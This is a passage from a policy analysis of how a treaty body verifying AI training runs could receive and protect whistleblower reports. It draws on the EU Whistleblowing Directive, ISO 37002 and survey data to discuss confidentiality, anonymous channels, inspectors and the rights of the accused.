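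The draft treaty's Executive Council votes on challenge inspections, and its members can't sensibly vote on a report they know nothing about. The office could tell them that it holds a credible report and show them evidence from other sources, such as data on power use. State A's delegate would have to stay away, but her sudden exclusion would warn State A. A small panel of the council could avoid this by meeting every week, whether or not it had anything to decide, with a changing membership that always left out the state under discussion. None of this would work under Scher and colleagues' version, because it gives the United States and China vetoes.

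States will object to financing an office they can't supervise. The objection has some merit, because a rival's intelligence service might recruit someone in the office, or the staff might be slow and careless. ISO 37002 also leaves ultimate accountability with the governing body, for good reason. An auditor with access to closed files could tell the council whether the office had followed its own rules, without revealing what any report contained. State A should have no more say than any other member in choosing the auditor.

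The treaty body can adopt the rules on access and seconded staff by itself. The guarantees for the budget, for appointments and against dismissal have to be in the treaty, because they bind the states that would otherwise make those decisions.

### The designated staff

Article 12(4) of the directive requires authorities to designate particular staff members for handling reports, and it gives them three duties.

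The staff first have to tell "any interested person" how reporting works, including people who may never report anything. In the test case, the employee could ask whether the treaty covers a run that has already started, or whether she may mention the chips but not the code. They should answer without asking for her name or employer, since she may still be deciding whether to trust them.

The designated staff also receive reports and follow them up. A national authority can give both tasks to the same people, but follow-up in a treaty body may require an inspection abroad by a team that needs engineers, interpreters and a security officer. The designated staff should keep control of the report and tell the inspectors only what to look for, so that the inspectors don't know a report exists and can't reveal it to their hosts.

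Their remaining duty is to stay in contact with the reporting person, to give feedback and to request more information. Only six people know about the run, so each question carries some risk of exposing her. If the staff ask for the cluster manager's name and an inspector later uses it, the lab will wonder who supplied it. One official should therefore handle all contact with the employee and know exactly what she has said.

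Article 12(5) requires "specific training" for these staff. Recital 74 mentions data protection, communication with the reporting person and suitable follow-up. For a treaty body, the training should also cover the basics of AI development. An official who can't tell a training run from ordinary customer use would have to consult other people about almost every report, and each consultation increases the number of people who know about it.

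### A tip to an inspector in the field

People don't always use the official channel. Suppose the employee met one of the treaty body's inspectors at a conference and kept his business card. While the inspector is in State A on a routine visit to a declared data center, with a government escort, she sends a description of the hidden run to his work e-mail.

Article 12(3) of the Directive applies when a report arrives through the wrong channel or reaches a staff member who doesn't handle reports. The staff member who receives it may not disclose anything that might identify the reporting person or the person concerned, and must promptly forward the report, unmodified, to the designated staff.

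The lab is the person concerned, so he may not tell his team leader that he has received a tip about it, even if he leaves out the employee's name. This protects the lab's reputation if the report is false. It also protects the employee, because with only six people, naming the lab nearly identifies her.

An inspector who receives a report should forward it unchanged, even though he might think it would help to translate it, correct an obvious error or put the main point at the top. If he replaces "since the third of the month" with "recently", the office can no longer work out how many weeks remain. If he deletes the sender's address to protect her, the designated staff can't contact her. He shouldn't answer her himself, because contact is their job and the lab may be watching her account.

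Article 11(6) requires an authority to pass a report to another authority in "a secure manner", but Article 12(3) has no such wording for a report that moves within one authority. This gap matters more for a treaty body than for a national authority, because a treaty inspector is probably forwarding the report over a hotel network in the country under suspicion, while a national official may only be e-mailing a colleague in the same building. The treaty body should give its inspectors an encrypted way to forward reports, and they should delete their own copy once the office that handles reports confirms that it has received the original. The country under suspicion could still seize an inspector's laptop at the airport, so the treaty would have to oblige states not to interfere with inspectors' papers and devices.

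The other gap is that Article 12(3) does not expressly forbid the inspector to act on what he has read. If the hidden cluster is an hour's drive away, he may be tempted to ask for a visit the next morning. His escort would notice the change of plan, and the lab would know that one of six people had talked. He should carry on with his planned visit until the office tells him otherwise. Waiting a day does little harm when the run has weeks to go, although it would do much more on the last day.

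All of this depends on the inspector knowing the rule. Everyone in the authority has to follow Article 12(3), but Article 12(5) requires training only for the designated staff, who are the people least likely to mishandle a report. In 2015 Britain's National Audit Office examined the bodies that British law designates to receive whistleblowers' reports and found that staff were often unaware of this role. ISO 37002 is better here because, besides a clause on competence (7.2), it has one on awareness (7.3), with separate parts on training for personnel in general and for leaders and other specific roles. A treaty body should teach the rule to everyone with a public e-mail address, including drivers, press officers and the director general.

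### What research finds about whistleblowing authorities

States have chosen very different institutions to receive reports. Transparency International's *Overview of whistleblowing institutional arrangements* (2021) describes many possible designs, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Local Whistleblowing Authorities* shows the range within the EU. France relies mainly on its Defender of Rights, a national ombudsman. Germany has a central reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice, a government agency. Finland's external channel is managed by the Office of the Chancellor of Justice.

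Vandekerckhove and Loyens tried to explain such differences in a chapter of *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life*, edited by Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove (2026). Vandekerckhove also led the development of ISO 37002. They divide the handling of whistleblowing into eight roles: raising awareness, training, legal support, psychological and career support, investigating wrongdoing, investigating reprisals, corrective action, and protection. They examine who performed each role in seven countries in 2018.

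Its measure of centralization divides the number of roles performed by each country's most active government agency by the number performed by anyone there, then adjusts for how much of the private sector the agency covers. The Netherlands scored 1, the maximum, because its House for Whistleblowers had all eight roles for the whole private sector. The United States scored 0.03 because one agency performed four of the seven roles found there, but only for a small part of the economy. A second measure, the share of the eight roles that civil society organizations take on, ranged from 0 in Norway to 0.5 in the United Kingdom and the United States.

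Vandekerckhove and Loyens conclude that countries tend to set up whistleblowing institutions the way they organize the rest of their economy. The state centralizes the roles where firms coordinate closely with unions and other institutions, while civil society groups fill the gaps where markets do most of the coordinating. They argue that this tendency weakens whistleblowing because it leaves existing institutions as they were. They recommend combining a strong central agency with active outside groups that hold it to account.

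The evidence for this recommendation is thin. The correlation between centralization and civil society involvement in the chapter's figures is about −0.53, which could easily arise by chance with only seven countries. The chapter also describes the Netherlands as high on both measures, although its civil society score is 0.12, the same as Australia's, which the chapter treats as low. The chapter acknowledges that the data predate the national laws that put the EU directive into effect. Most importantly, neither measure records whether an agency stopped any wrongdoing or protected anyone.

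The Dutch case is more instructive than the correlations. The House for Whistleblowers opened in 2016 with a broader mandate than any other agency in the sample, and officials elsewhere saw it as a model. It completed no investigations in its first two years. By 2020 it was planning to give up some of its roles and coordinate other organizations instead. A treaty body could likewise have every guarantee of independence and still be useless to lab employees, whose reports lose much of their value after ten weeks.

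The data came from a wider project on 11 countries, which combined documents with 21 interviews of officials and academics. The project found that Australia's ombudsman often sent reports back to the whistleblower's own department for investigation. Earlier Australian research had found that this practice revealed whistleblowers' identities and made agencies less effective at stopping wrongdoing. In the test case, the equivalent would be a treaty body that asked State A to investigate.

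The countries also disagreed about whether one agency should investigate both the wrongdoing and any retaliation. Most kept the two apart, because an official who is trying to save an employee's job may find it hard to stay neutral about her allegations. Interviewees in Belgium and the Netherlands, where the same department did both, said the issues are too entangled to separate. If the lab dismisses the employee, that is evidence that it has something to hide, so the people investigating the run should hear about it. But the official who has spoken with her every week for two months should not decide whether State A broke the treaty. The treaty body could have different people handle retaliation and the alleged breach, and require those handling retaliation to tell the others about it.

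Written rules may not change how staff regard whistleblowers. In the same volume, Trygstad, Ødegård and Engelstad surveyed managers in Denmark, England, Ireland and Norway, and found that neither collective agreements nor whistleblowing procedures affected managers' attitudes toward whistleblowing. Their evidence on institutions in general was inconclusive, and they studied employers, who have more reason than an outside authority to resent a whistleblower. But inspectors could come to resent informants too, because inspectors depend on the goodwill of the states they visit, and an employee's tip can spoil it. The treaty body should check applicants to the reports office for this resentment, because training may not remove it.

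## Confidentiality of identity and its legal exceptions

The EU Whistleblowing Directive imposes a broad duty to keep a reporting person's identity secret, but it makes an exception for legal obligations, so even staff who respect whistleblowers may have to name one if the law requires it. A treaty body could copy the duty almost word for word. If it also copied the exception, a state could pass a law entitling itself to the name of an AI lab employee who made a report.

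### What Article 16 requires

Article 16(1) of the directive prohibits disclosing a reporting person's identity to anyone except the authorized staff who receive or follow up on reports, unless that person explicitly consents. The same protection covers any other information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the person's identity. A lab can't obtain consent to disclosure in advance through its employment contracts, because Article 24 bars any waiver of the directive's rights.

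In the test case, the report will probably mention some of the other five people who know about the run. Under Recital 76, authorities should also protect the identities of witnesses and colleagues at all stages of the procedure. Recital 77 applies a duty of professional secrecy whenever staff pass the data on, inside or outside the authority.

Under the exception in Article 16(2), an authority may disclose the reporting person's identity only where EU or national law imposes a "necessary and proportionate obligation" to do so in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings. One purpose of such disclosure is to safeguard the rights of defense of the person concerned. Recital 82 gives Directive 2012/13/EU, on the right to information in criminal proceedings, as a possible source of the obligation.

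Article 16(3) requires the authority to tell the reporting person before it discloses her identity, and to explain its reasons in writing. It may omit the warning if giving it would jeopardize the investigation or the proceedings. The article sets no minimum notice period and gives her no right to object, so an authority could comply by writing to her an hour beforehand.

Under recital 82, confidentiality should not apply to someone who has intentionally revealed her identity in a public disclosure. A treaty body should read this narrowly, because an employee who criticizes the lab on television has not revealed that she also sent the treaty body a floor plan.

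States must penalize people who breach the duty of confidentiality (Article 23(1)(d)). If the treaty gives the organization's staff immunity from prosecution in State B, it should make an exception for this offense.

### ISO's definition

ISO defines confidential whistleblowing as reporting in which the recipient knows the whistleblower's identity but doesn't disclose it beyond a "need to know basis" without consent, "unless required by law". Like Article 16, the definition also covers any information that can identify the whistleblower.

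ISO 37002's "need to know" is looser than the directive's rule, under which the authority decides in advance who has access. An inspector on his way to the lab may sincerely believe he needs to know who sent the tip. The 2020 draft of the standard had no such phrase, but it allowed disclosure when a "legal and/or investigation process" required it (ISO, 2020). The final text is stricter because an organization's own investigation no longer overrides the whistleblower's refusal, although an investigator could still claim a need to know. The French edition of the final standard omits the need-to-know phrase, so under its wording even an investigator needs consent or a legal requirement. Treaties often have several equally authoritative language versions, and State A's lawyers could exploit a difference like this.

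The standard also leaves open whose law can require disclosure. This fits ISO's general practice of avoiding legal terms that would tie its standards to one legal tradition. Casanovas Ysla (2022) describes this practice in *Guía práctica para la gestión de la denuncia de irregularidades*, drawing on his experience as one of the experts who drafted the standard. A company can ask its lawyers which laws apply to it, but a treaty body with members on every continent would get a different answer from each member.

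ISO 37002 has separate clauses on data protection (7.5.4) and confidentiality (7.5.5). According to Integrity Asia's *What does ISO 37002 WMS say about confidentiality of the whistleblower?* (2022), clause 7.5.5 calls for confidentiality for the subject of the report as well as the whistleblower. Integrity Asia, which sells a reporting service, writes that nobody may disclose a whistleblower's identity without the whistleblower's consent, but omits the exception in ISO's own definition. A treaty body should tell employees about any exceptions to confidentiality, because an employee who believes it is absolute may take risks that she would otherwise avoid.

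ISO 37002 treats careless disclosure of a whistleblower's identity more strictly than the directive does. It lists disclosure of identity among the harms that detrimental conduct can cause, and it counts a failure to take reasonable care as detrimental conduct. A treaty body that carelessly exposed an employee would therefore have engaged in detrimental conduct, as would a lab that dismissed her. Under the directive, the same carelessness would breach Article 16 but would not be retaliation, which has to be prompted by the report.

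### Whose law can require disclosure

Inside the EU, the exception in Article 16(2) is tolerable because other law limits it. A national law that forces an authority to name a reporting person has to be necessary and proportionate, and the government doesn't have the final say on whether it is. An employee in Lyon could challenge the disclosure in a French court, which could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both her and the person she has accused.

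None of this would restrain State A. Its parliament could require anyone who receives information about "strategic computing facilities" to identify the source to the interior ministry, and the police could then open an inquiry into the leak. That would create an obligation under national law in the context of an investigation by a national authority. The obligation would still have to be "necessary and proportionate", but those words offer little protection, because the source's name is by definition necessary to an investigation whose purpose is to find her.

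State A's police can't search an office in State B themselves, but State A could ask State B's police to seize records there. Mondaq's *ISO 37002 Best Practices In Whistleblowing Management Systems* notes that state authorities may have the right to seize confidential information for specific purposes. The treaty therefore has to make the organization's archives immune from search and seizure before any rule on confidentiality can work. Even then, if the treaty body had adopted Article 16(2) as its own rule, State A could argue that the body had agreed to hand over names whenever a national law required it.

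The rule should exclude every state's law in every case. If it excluded only the law of the state under suspicion, State A could ask an ally to open an investigation and make the request. A treaty body that normally cooperated with national courts but refused State A would also confirm that it held a report about State A.

### A replacement for the exception

In plain words, the replacement could run as follows:

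1. The reports office will not tell anyone outside it who made a report, or anything from which they could work it out, unless the reporting person explicitly agrees.
2. No state's law, court order or request can require the office to do so.
3. Even if the person agrees, the office may reveal the name only on the order of a panel of independent judges, none of them from the state under suspicion. The judges must find that someone's safety or fair trial depends on the name, and that nothing less revealing would be enough.
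4. Before the judges decide, the office will tell the person who would learn the name and why, using the means of contact that the person chose. The person may refuse, and the refusal is final.
5. If an accused individual can't answer the report fairly without the name, the organization may not use the report against that individual.

Requiring judges' approval even when the employee has consented to disclosure would help protect her from coercion. State A could, for example, arrest her brother and offer to release him once she lets the treaty body confirm her name. The judges could refuse if they suspected pressure, and she could truthfully tell the police that the decision was not hers.

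The fourth rule has no exception for warnings that might jeopardize an investigation, since a person can't veto a disclosure she doesn't know about. It also drops the directive's requirement for a written explanation, because a letter from the treaty body would give State A strong evidence that she made the report if State A found it.

A reporter may be unreachable when the office needs her agreement to disclose her identity, for example if the police have detained her and another country offers to press for her release. The office should ask her at the start whom it may tell if she stops answering. Her answer would count as agreement, and a single judge could approve the disclosure the same day.

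Governments will object that an absolute veto protects criminals. A person who reports the run might also have stolen the model's weights, and State A would have a legitimate interest in catching her. It could still investigate the theft with its own evidence, as it would have done if she had never contacted the treaty body. False reports are a harder case, because the veto would let some people escape the penalties that Article 23(2) of the directive requires for knowingly reporting false information. The office could still clear the people they accused by certifying that the report was false, without naming its author. The veto should remain absolute even if some liars go unpunished, because once the treaty body identifies an employee to her government, other employees in that country will probably stop reporting.

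The treaty body can bind itself to keep silent, but a limit on what states may demand has to be in the treaty. The treaty should also forbid states and labs from searching for the source, because Article 16 of the Directive restrains those who already know the source's identity and wouldn't stop a lab from going through the phone records of six possible sources.

### When the facts identify the source

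A lab that knows it has only six suspects may not need the name. In one version of the test case, the six people know different things about the run:

| | Site | Number of chips | Start date | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | yes | no | no | yes |
| Finance director | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hardware engineer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Security officer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Research lead | no | yes | yes | yes |
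| Training engineer | no | no | yes | yes |

The hardware engineer reports the run and gives the site, the number of chips and the start date. An inspection request has to name the site, which four of the six people know. If the request also gives the number of chips, only the finance director and the hardware engineer could have supplied both facts. If it adds the start date, only the engineer could have supplied all three, and the office would have revealed her identity to the lab without naming her.

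Article 16(1) would prohibit that request unless the engineer consented, because the lab could deduce her identity from it. The rule on deduction therefore applies to the wording of every message that leaves the office, as well as to access to the file. The directive doesn't specify whose ability to deduce matters. A stranger would learn nothing about the engineer from the same request, so the treaty body should ask what the lab's managers could deduce, given what they already know.

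The reports office can't answer that question alone, because the engineer, not the office, knows who attended which meeting. An official should go through the facts with her one at a time, asking who else knows each one and where she learned it. The source matters because an exact figure can reveal the document it came from. If the purchase order lists 10,112 chips and everyone in the lab speaks of 10,000, the exact number points to someone who has seen the order. The lab could even set a trap by giving each of the six a slightly different end date and seeing which one came back.

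Timing can also reveal her identity. If the request arrives the morning after a meeting that only two of the six attended, the lab will suspect those two. Waiting a week would help, but it would use up a tenth of the remaining time.

A safer request would rest on facts that an outsider could have found. At roughly a kilowatt each, 10,000 chips draw about 10 megawatts. If the treaty body monitors electricity use, it could ask to inspect every undeclared site in the region that draws more than 8 megawatts. If there were five such sites, the power data would plausibly explain the visit to the lab without a report from its staff. But the inspectors would have to cover five sites instead of one, and State A would complain of a fishing expedition. The explanation also has to be true, so the office should cite power data only if it has the data and the data would justify an inspection without the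 report. If State A caught the treaty body inventing a reason, other governments would doubt the body's later requests.

Sometimes even the minimum disclosure can identify the reporter. If the engineer were the only one of the six who knew the site, naming it would identify her, and under the replacement rule she could block the request. The treaty body could then lose its only chance to inspect the run before it ends. She would probably agree to the request in most cases, since she reported the run in order to stop it. But the official should explain the risk of being identified before she reveals the location, while she can still withhold it.

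### The rights of the accused

Secrecy disadvantages the people a report accuses. Article 22(1) of the directive guarantees persons concerned an effective remedy, a fair trial, the presumption of innocence and the rights of defense, including the right to be heard and the right to see their file. States may give reporting persons more protection than the directive requires, but not by weakening these rights.

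Article 22(2) also protects the identity of persons concerned while an investigation is under way, and Article 22(3) extends the rules on channel design, personal data and records to them. Article 16's consent requirement does not extend to them, so an authority can mention a lab to a witness without the lab's consent. Confidentiality during the investigation benefits both the lab and the employee who reported it. Afterwards the treaty body may name the lab, but its published findings must still leave out any detail that could identify the employee.

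If the lab deceived State A's government, the chief executive could go to prison based on what the inspectors found, so his rights of defense matter. He may have good reason to ask who reported him, because the source might secretly work for a competitor or might have started the run herself under his login. In the second case, her name would be central to his defense, and a court inside the EU could obtain it under Article 16(2).

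Under the fifth replacement rule, the treaty body would not use her report against him, but that doesn't always protect him. If she planted the evidence, the inspectors' measurements are as misleading as her report. An independent lawyer could examine the whole file on his behalf, question her through the reports office and argue before the panel of judges, without telling him who she is. This would protect him less than knowing her name, because he might recognize a lie that the lawyer missed. If the judges concluded that he could not have a fair trial without the name, and she still refused to be named, the treaty body should withhold from his prosecutors everything it found because of her report. A guilty executive might then go free, but the treaty body could accept that because its task is to establish whether State A complied, not to convict executives.

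### When the accused is a state

The directive defines a person concerned as a natural or legal person (Article 5(10)), a definition written for companies rather than governments. Some of the Article 22 rights would still make sense for State A. It should have a hearing before the treaty body finds a violation, and it should see the evidence behind the finding. The treaty body should also avoid announcing a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong.

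The case for showing State A the whole file is much weaker than it is for an individual defendant. An individual needs to see the file because the prosecution has police, laboratories and money, while he may have only a lawyer. State A has its own police, and it can send officials into the data center, read the computer logs and question everyone there. If the allegation is false, State A can prove this by opening the data center to inspection, without knowing who made the allegation.

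State A could reply that a rival had bribed an employee to invent the run, and that it can't expose the plot without her name. This concern is reasonable, and the treaty body should meet it by never basing a finding against a state on a confidential report. The report would only justify an inspection. The finding would rest on what the inspectors measured, all of which State A could examine and dispute. A fabricated report would then lead to an inspection that found nothing, which would embarrass the treaty body but do little harm to State A.

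This limit would matter most if State A refused to admit the inspectors. The employee's report might then be the only evidence of the run, and the treaty body could not declare that the run existed. It could still find that State A had broken its duty to allow inspections, which is easy to prove without her report but may matter less to other governments than an undeclared training run.

### Personal data

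The most useful part of Article 17 for the treaty body to copy into its own data protection rules is the second paragraph. It bars authorities from collecting personal data that are manifestly irrelevant to a report, and requires them to delete such data without undue delay if they collect them by accident. If an employee attaches a staff directory with 300 home addresses to show who runs a project, the office should keep the few relevant entries and delete the rest.

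Irrelevant data can also expose the source. A spreadsheet may contain the user name of the person who last saved it, and a photograph may contain data on when and where she took it. The office should remove this data from every copy that staff use for analysis.

The accused can also use data protection law to try to identify a reporter. In the EU, people can ask an organization what data it holds about them and where the data came from. If a lab's chief executive made such a request to the treaty body, he might infer even from a refusal that a report existed. Under Recitals 84 and 85 of the Directive, states should restrict these rights as far as necessary to prevent attempts to identify reporting persons. The treaty body could tell everyone who asks that it neither confirms nor denies holding reports about them. Under the recitals, a restriction may last only as long as it is necessary,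 so people who were wrongly accused should eventually be able to learn about the report and correct the record.

### Records

Article 18(1) requires authorities to record every report they receive, in compliance with Article 16, and to keep the record for no longer than is necessary and proportionate. According to recital 86, every report should be retrievable, and authorities should be able to use the information as evidence.

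A verification body has a particular need for old reports. A technician's count of 10,000 chips may prove nothing on its own. If an engineer from the same lab mentions an undeclared model two years later, the two reports together could show where and when the lab trained it. The treaty body would miss the connection if it had deleted the first report when it closed the case.

The rest of Article 18 deals with spoken reports. If the employee calls a recorded line and consents, the authority may keep the recording or a complete and accurate transcript. If the line is unrecorded, the authority may write minutes of the call. If she asks for a meeting and consents to a record, the authority must keep a complete and accurate one, as a recording or minutes. It must offer her the chance to check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes.

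These rules make sense where a report may end up in court. A signed transcript shows that the official didn't distort what the whistleblower said, and makes it harder for anyone to pressure her into changing her account. But the same records endanger the employee in State A, because the recording contains her voice and the transcript her signature. If someone steals the file, State A will have proof, in her own words, of what she disclosed.

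The treaty body can do without both, since its findings won't rest on her testimony. An official could write a summary in his own words, read it back to her, note under a case number that she agreed, and then erase any recording. The summary would lose some detail, and a later dispute about what she said would be hard to resolve. She should still have the chance to correct it, because an error in the location or the dates could send the inspectors to the wrong place.

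The facts and the name also need different storage periods. The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who have access. If the risk is 1% a year, it reaches about 26% over thirty years. The office could keep the facts for the life of the treaty but store the name separately, on its own equipment. ISO 37002's bibliography lists standards on information security and on personal data in public clouds, but even a well-secured cloud is unsuitable if its operator has to obey State A's courts.

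The office should offer to keep a sealed record of the employee's identity after the case closes, until she asks for its release or destruction. The lab might dismiss her three years later, and she would then need to prove that she had made a report. A receipt would give her that proof, but the police could find it in her apartment. Deleting her name as soon as the case closes would best protect it from theft, but the office could then no longer confirm that she had reported.

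## Anonymous reports and contact with an unknown source

If a reports office never learns an employee's name, it can't leak the name, and nobody can steal it from the files. But the office also can't call her with questions or confirm later that she was the source. The European Union's directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. A treaty body would have to decide this for itself, and its sources would face greater risks, with less legal protection, than people who report under the directive.

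### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

ISO distinguishes three kinds of whistleblowing. In open whistleblowing, the person gives her identity and doesn't ask the recipient to keep it secret. In confidential whistleblowing, the recipient knows who she is but shares her identity only with people who need to know it. In anonymous whistleblowing, the recipient gets the information without her disclosing her identity. An anonymous source therefore relies mostly on her own care to stay unidentified, rather than on the recipient's staff and computers as a confidential source does.

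ISO's definition of anonymity covers only what the person discloses, so a report can be anonymous even if a reader can work out who wrote it. In the version of the test case where the six employees know different things, an unsigned report giving the site, the number of chips and the start date could only come from the hardware engineer. Anonymous reports therefore need the same confidentiality as signed ones, and an official who guesses the author should not share the guess.

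Authorities sometimes define the term more narrowly. For its *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025), the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA) surveyed its members and counted a report as anonymous only if it came without a name, telephone number, e-mail or postal address. By that definition, a report from a throwaway e-mail account is not anonymous. ISO's definition suits a treaty body better, because an employee should be able to leave a means of contact without giving up her anonymity.

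### What the directive requires

Under Article 6(2) of the EU Whistleblowing Directive, member states decide whether companies and authorities have to "accept and follow up on anonymous reports", except where other EU law already required them to allow anonymous reporting.

Article 6(3) requires states to protect an employee who reports anonymously but is later identified and suffers retaliation. She has the same protection as someone who signed a report, provided she meets the same test of reasonable belief. For example, if an engineer's manager in Lyon recognizes her writing style and dismisses her, she doesn't lose her case because she left out her name.

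A treaty would need a rule like Article 6(3) among the duties it places on states. An anonymous source may later have to prove that she wrote her report. The treaty body could help by giving each source a long random code when she reports, which she could later produce as proof. She should memorize the code, because a written copy would be as dangerous as a receipt if the police found it.

Recital 30 of the European Union's 2019 directive also excludes registered informants who report to enforcement authorities for a reward, because separate procedures guarantee their anonymity "in order to protect their physical integrity". The authorities list these informants in databases, so in ISO's terms their reports are confidential, not anonymous. But the recital implies that people in physical danger need more secrecy than people who might lose a job, and the employee in State A may face similar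 danger if she exposes her own government.

### What member states have chosen

According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), about half of the national laws implementing the directive regulate anonymous reports, and most of those require at least the authorities to accept them. In NEIWA's survey, 72% of the authorities worked under a law that explicitly allows anonymous reports, 14% under one that forbids them, and 14% under one that is silent or sets special conditions. These are percentages of authorities rather than countries. Belgium and Spain each have several authorities, and a few of those surveyed are from outside the EU.

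A law that allows anonymous reports doesn't always require anyone to read them. The examples NEIWA collected show how far the rules differ:

| Place | Rule on anonymous reports |
|---|---|
| Belgium (federal law) | Accepted, but private entities with fewer than 250 workers may refuse them |
| Romania | Examined if they contain indications of a violation |
| Ireland | Recipients may accept them but need not |
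| Czech Republic | Not prohibited, but nobody has to accept or investigate them |
| Netherlands | Possible only through a lawyer or confidant |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Latvia | Not allowed |

The rules on anonymous reports vary even within Belgium. The ombudsman of the German-speaking Community is not allowed to accept them, while the ombudsman in Brussels does, although the law it works under doesn't mention them.

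In April 2026, NEIWA (2026) asked the European Commission to make acceptance of anonymous reports mandatory throughout the EU. If a state requires acceptance, the Commission insists that these reports be handled like all others, with the same follow-up and procedural rights. In remarks attached to the submission, some NEIWA members objected that authorities need a special system to meet these requirements, so states may decide not to require acceptance at all. This is a reasonable worry for a small national office that gets most of its reports on paper. A treaty body could build the system from the start, and would need exceptions only for reports that arrive with no means of reply, such as an unsigned letter.

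### Why a treaty should require acceptance

Giving her name helps an employee inside the EU, because the authority then knows whom to protect and a court can act against her employer. The treaty body can offer an employee in State A very little of this, so secrecy has to provide much of the protection that law provides inside the EU.

Confidentiality provides some of that secrecy, but the employee has to trust the reports office to maintain it. From State A, she can't tell whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone there. If she leaves her name out of the report, no one in the office can leak it, but the lab can still deduce her identity from the facts she provides.

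Some kinds of help, such as the asylum and safe travel in the draft treaty's Article X, require a name because no state can issue travel papers to an unknown person. The employee should therefore be able to start anonymously and identify herself later if she needs that help. The office's reporting form should not ask for her name, because she can't become anonymous again once the staff know it.

Article X already calls for "optionally anonymous" channels, but it is unclear who has the option. State A's lawyers could read the wording as letting the treaty body decide whether to offer anonymity. A clearer rule would require the body to accept and follow up on reports whether or not the sender gives a name. If the treaty omits this rule, the body could adopt it.

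### Credibility, planted reports and the two-way inbox

The authorities in NEIWA's survey most often complained that anonymous reports contain too little information, are hard to assess for credibility and are therefore hard to follow up. Some also can't verify that the person reporting learned of the breach through work. This would matter less to a treaty body that accepted information from anyone. The other problems are serious, although Ireland's police ombudsman told NEIWA that an anonymous disclosure had led to a successful prosecution. A treaty body that used reports only to decide where to inspect would need less from them than a prosecutor does.

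Planted reports are more worrying. A rival of State A could invent a hidden run to get foreign inspectors into a competitor's data center. State A could also plant a report about itself and learn the office's methods by watching how it reacted. The directive's penalties for knowingly false reports would not deter an author nobody can find.

Requiring a name would not solve the problem of fabricated reports. An intelligence service that can invent a training run can probably also persuade or pay a real employee to sign the report. The employee's veto over disclosure would then block any penalty. The treaty body would gain more from checking the content of reports, and to do that it must be able to ask the source questions.

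It can do so through a two-way inbox. The employee fills in a form on a website and receives a random code. She later enters the code to read and answer the office's questions, and the office never learns her address. In NEIWA's survey, 11 of 23 authorities had such a tool, most of them using the open-source platform GlobaLeaks. Six had no tool, and another six used substitutes such as anonymized e-mail addresses or intermediaries. The EU AI Office also offers an inbox to people who report AI developers.

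A made-up example shows how questioning anonymous sources can help the office choose which sites to inspect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 anonymous reports of hidden runs are true. The office first checks power data and keeps only the reports about sites with unexplained consumption. If the data show such consumption at 90% of the sites with a hidden run and 10% of the others, 45 true reports and 95 false ones remain, and about a third of inspections would find a run. The office then asks each remaining source for a detail it can verify elsewhere, such as the date of a chip delivery. If 80% of the real insiders and 10% of the others answer correctly, 36 true reports and about 10 false ones remain, and nearly four in five inspections would find a run.

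These percentages would be much worse against an intelligence service, which would pick a site with high power use and prepare its answers. The inbox filters out cranks and mistaken outsiders far better than it filters out professionals. Against professionals, the treaty body is protected mainly because a false report can lead only to an inspection that finds nothing.

NEIWA found that anonymous reports led to investigations much more often where the authority had an inbox or a substitute for one. But only nine respondents could give a figure, and authorities that set up an inbox may also try harder. Germany and Ireland reported that some sources stop answering. The employee in State A might have good reason to stop, since someone could see her each time she visits the inbox. If she can safely log in every two weeks, the office gets about five exchanges before the run ends. The form should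 therefore ask for all the essentials at once, including who else knows each fact.

The Dutch approach, in which a lawyer presents the report, also gives the office someone to question. The lawyer could confirm that the source works at the lab without naming her. But the source would have to confide in one more person, and State A could watch or arrest a lawyer who practiced there. A lawyer in another country would be safer if the source could reach one unobserved. A treaty body should accept reports through lawyers but, unlike the Netherlands, should not require a lawyer.

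### What past whistleblowers did

The best-known whistleblowers mostly used their own names. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and 73% took place in the United States. Beri and Baker used press reports, interviews and academic sources to fill in 58 data fields for each case.

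Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Between 57% and 67% of the whole sample suffered retaliation, a range that reflects three cases with unclear evidence. At least 20% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13% received death threats.

A treaty body can't use the 13% figure to estimate how many lab employees would want anonymity. The figure comes from a list of famous whistleblowers, which is unlikely to include people whose names never came out, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The sample is also small, and even if it were unbiased, four cases in 30 would be compatible with a true share between about 4% and 31%. By comparison, at least four European authorities receive most of their reports anonymously.

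The retaliation figure has similar problems. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the sample may well overstate how common it is. The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, and leaves out anyone too frightened to report. It can't show whether anonymity prevents retaliation, because four anonymous cases are too few to compare with the other 26. It also can't show how well an official anonymous channel would work, since all four anonymous sources went to journalists or WikiLeaks.

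Beri and Baker still recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform. Their recommendation doesn't depend on the 13%, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. They also mention an advantage of reporting openly, since publicity makes retaliation easier to see and may deter it. A well-known researcher in State A might reasonably prefer to report openly, so a treaty body should allow all three of ISO's options.

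### Writing, calling and meeting

Article 12(2) of the EU directive requires authorities to accept reports both in writing and orally. They can take oral reports by telephone or another voice messaging system, and they must meet in person, within a reasonable time, with anyone who asks. Article 9(2) lets companies accept only written or only oral reports, but a company that accepts oral reports must also grant requests for meetings.

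Having more reporting routes is convenient for an employee in Lyon, but in State A each route can expose the employee who uses it. If she phones the treaty body, the phone company's records show the call even if nobody listens to it. If she flies to State B for a meeting, the lab only has to check which of six people were away that day. She is also no longer anonymous to the official she meets, even if she doesn't give a name.

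Written reports are safer, but the directive doesn't require a website for submitting them. Some of NEIWA's members want it to. A treaty body should have to run one, because it can't send questions back to the unknown sender of a letter. Sweden and the Valencian anti-fraud agency in Spain also keep physical suggestion boxes, which leave no electronic trace, but a box in State B would help only someone already there.

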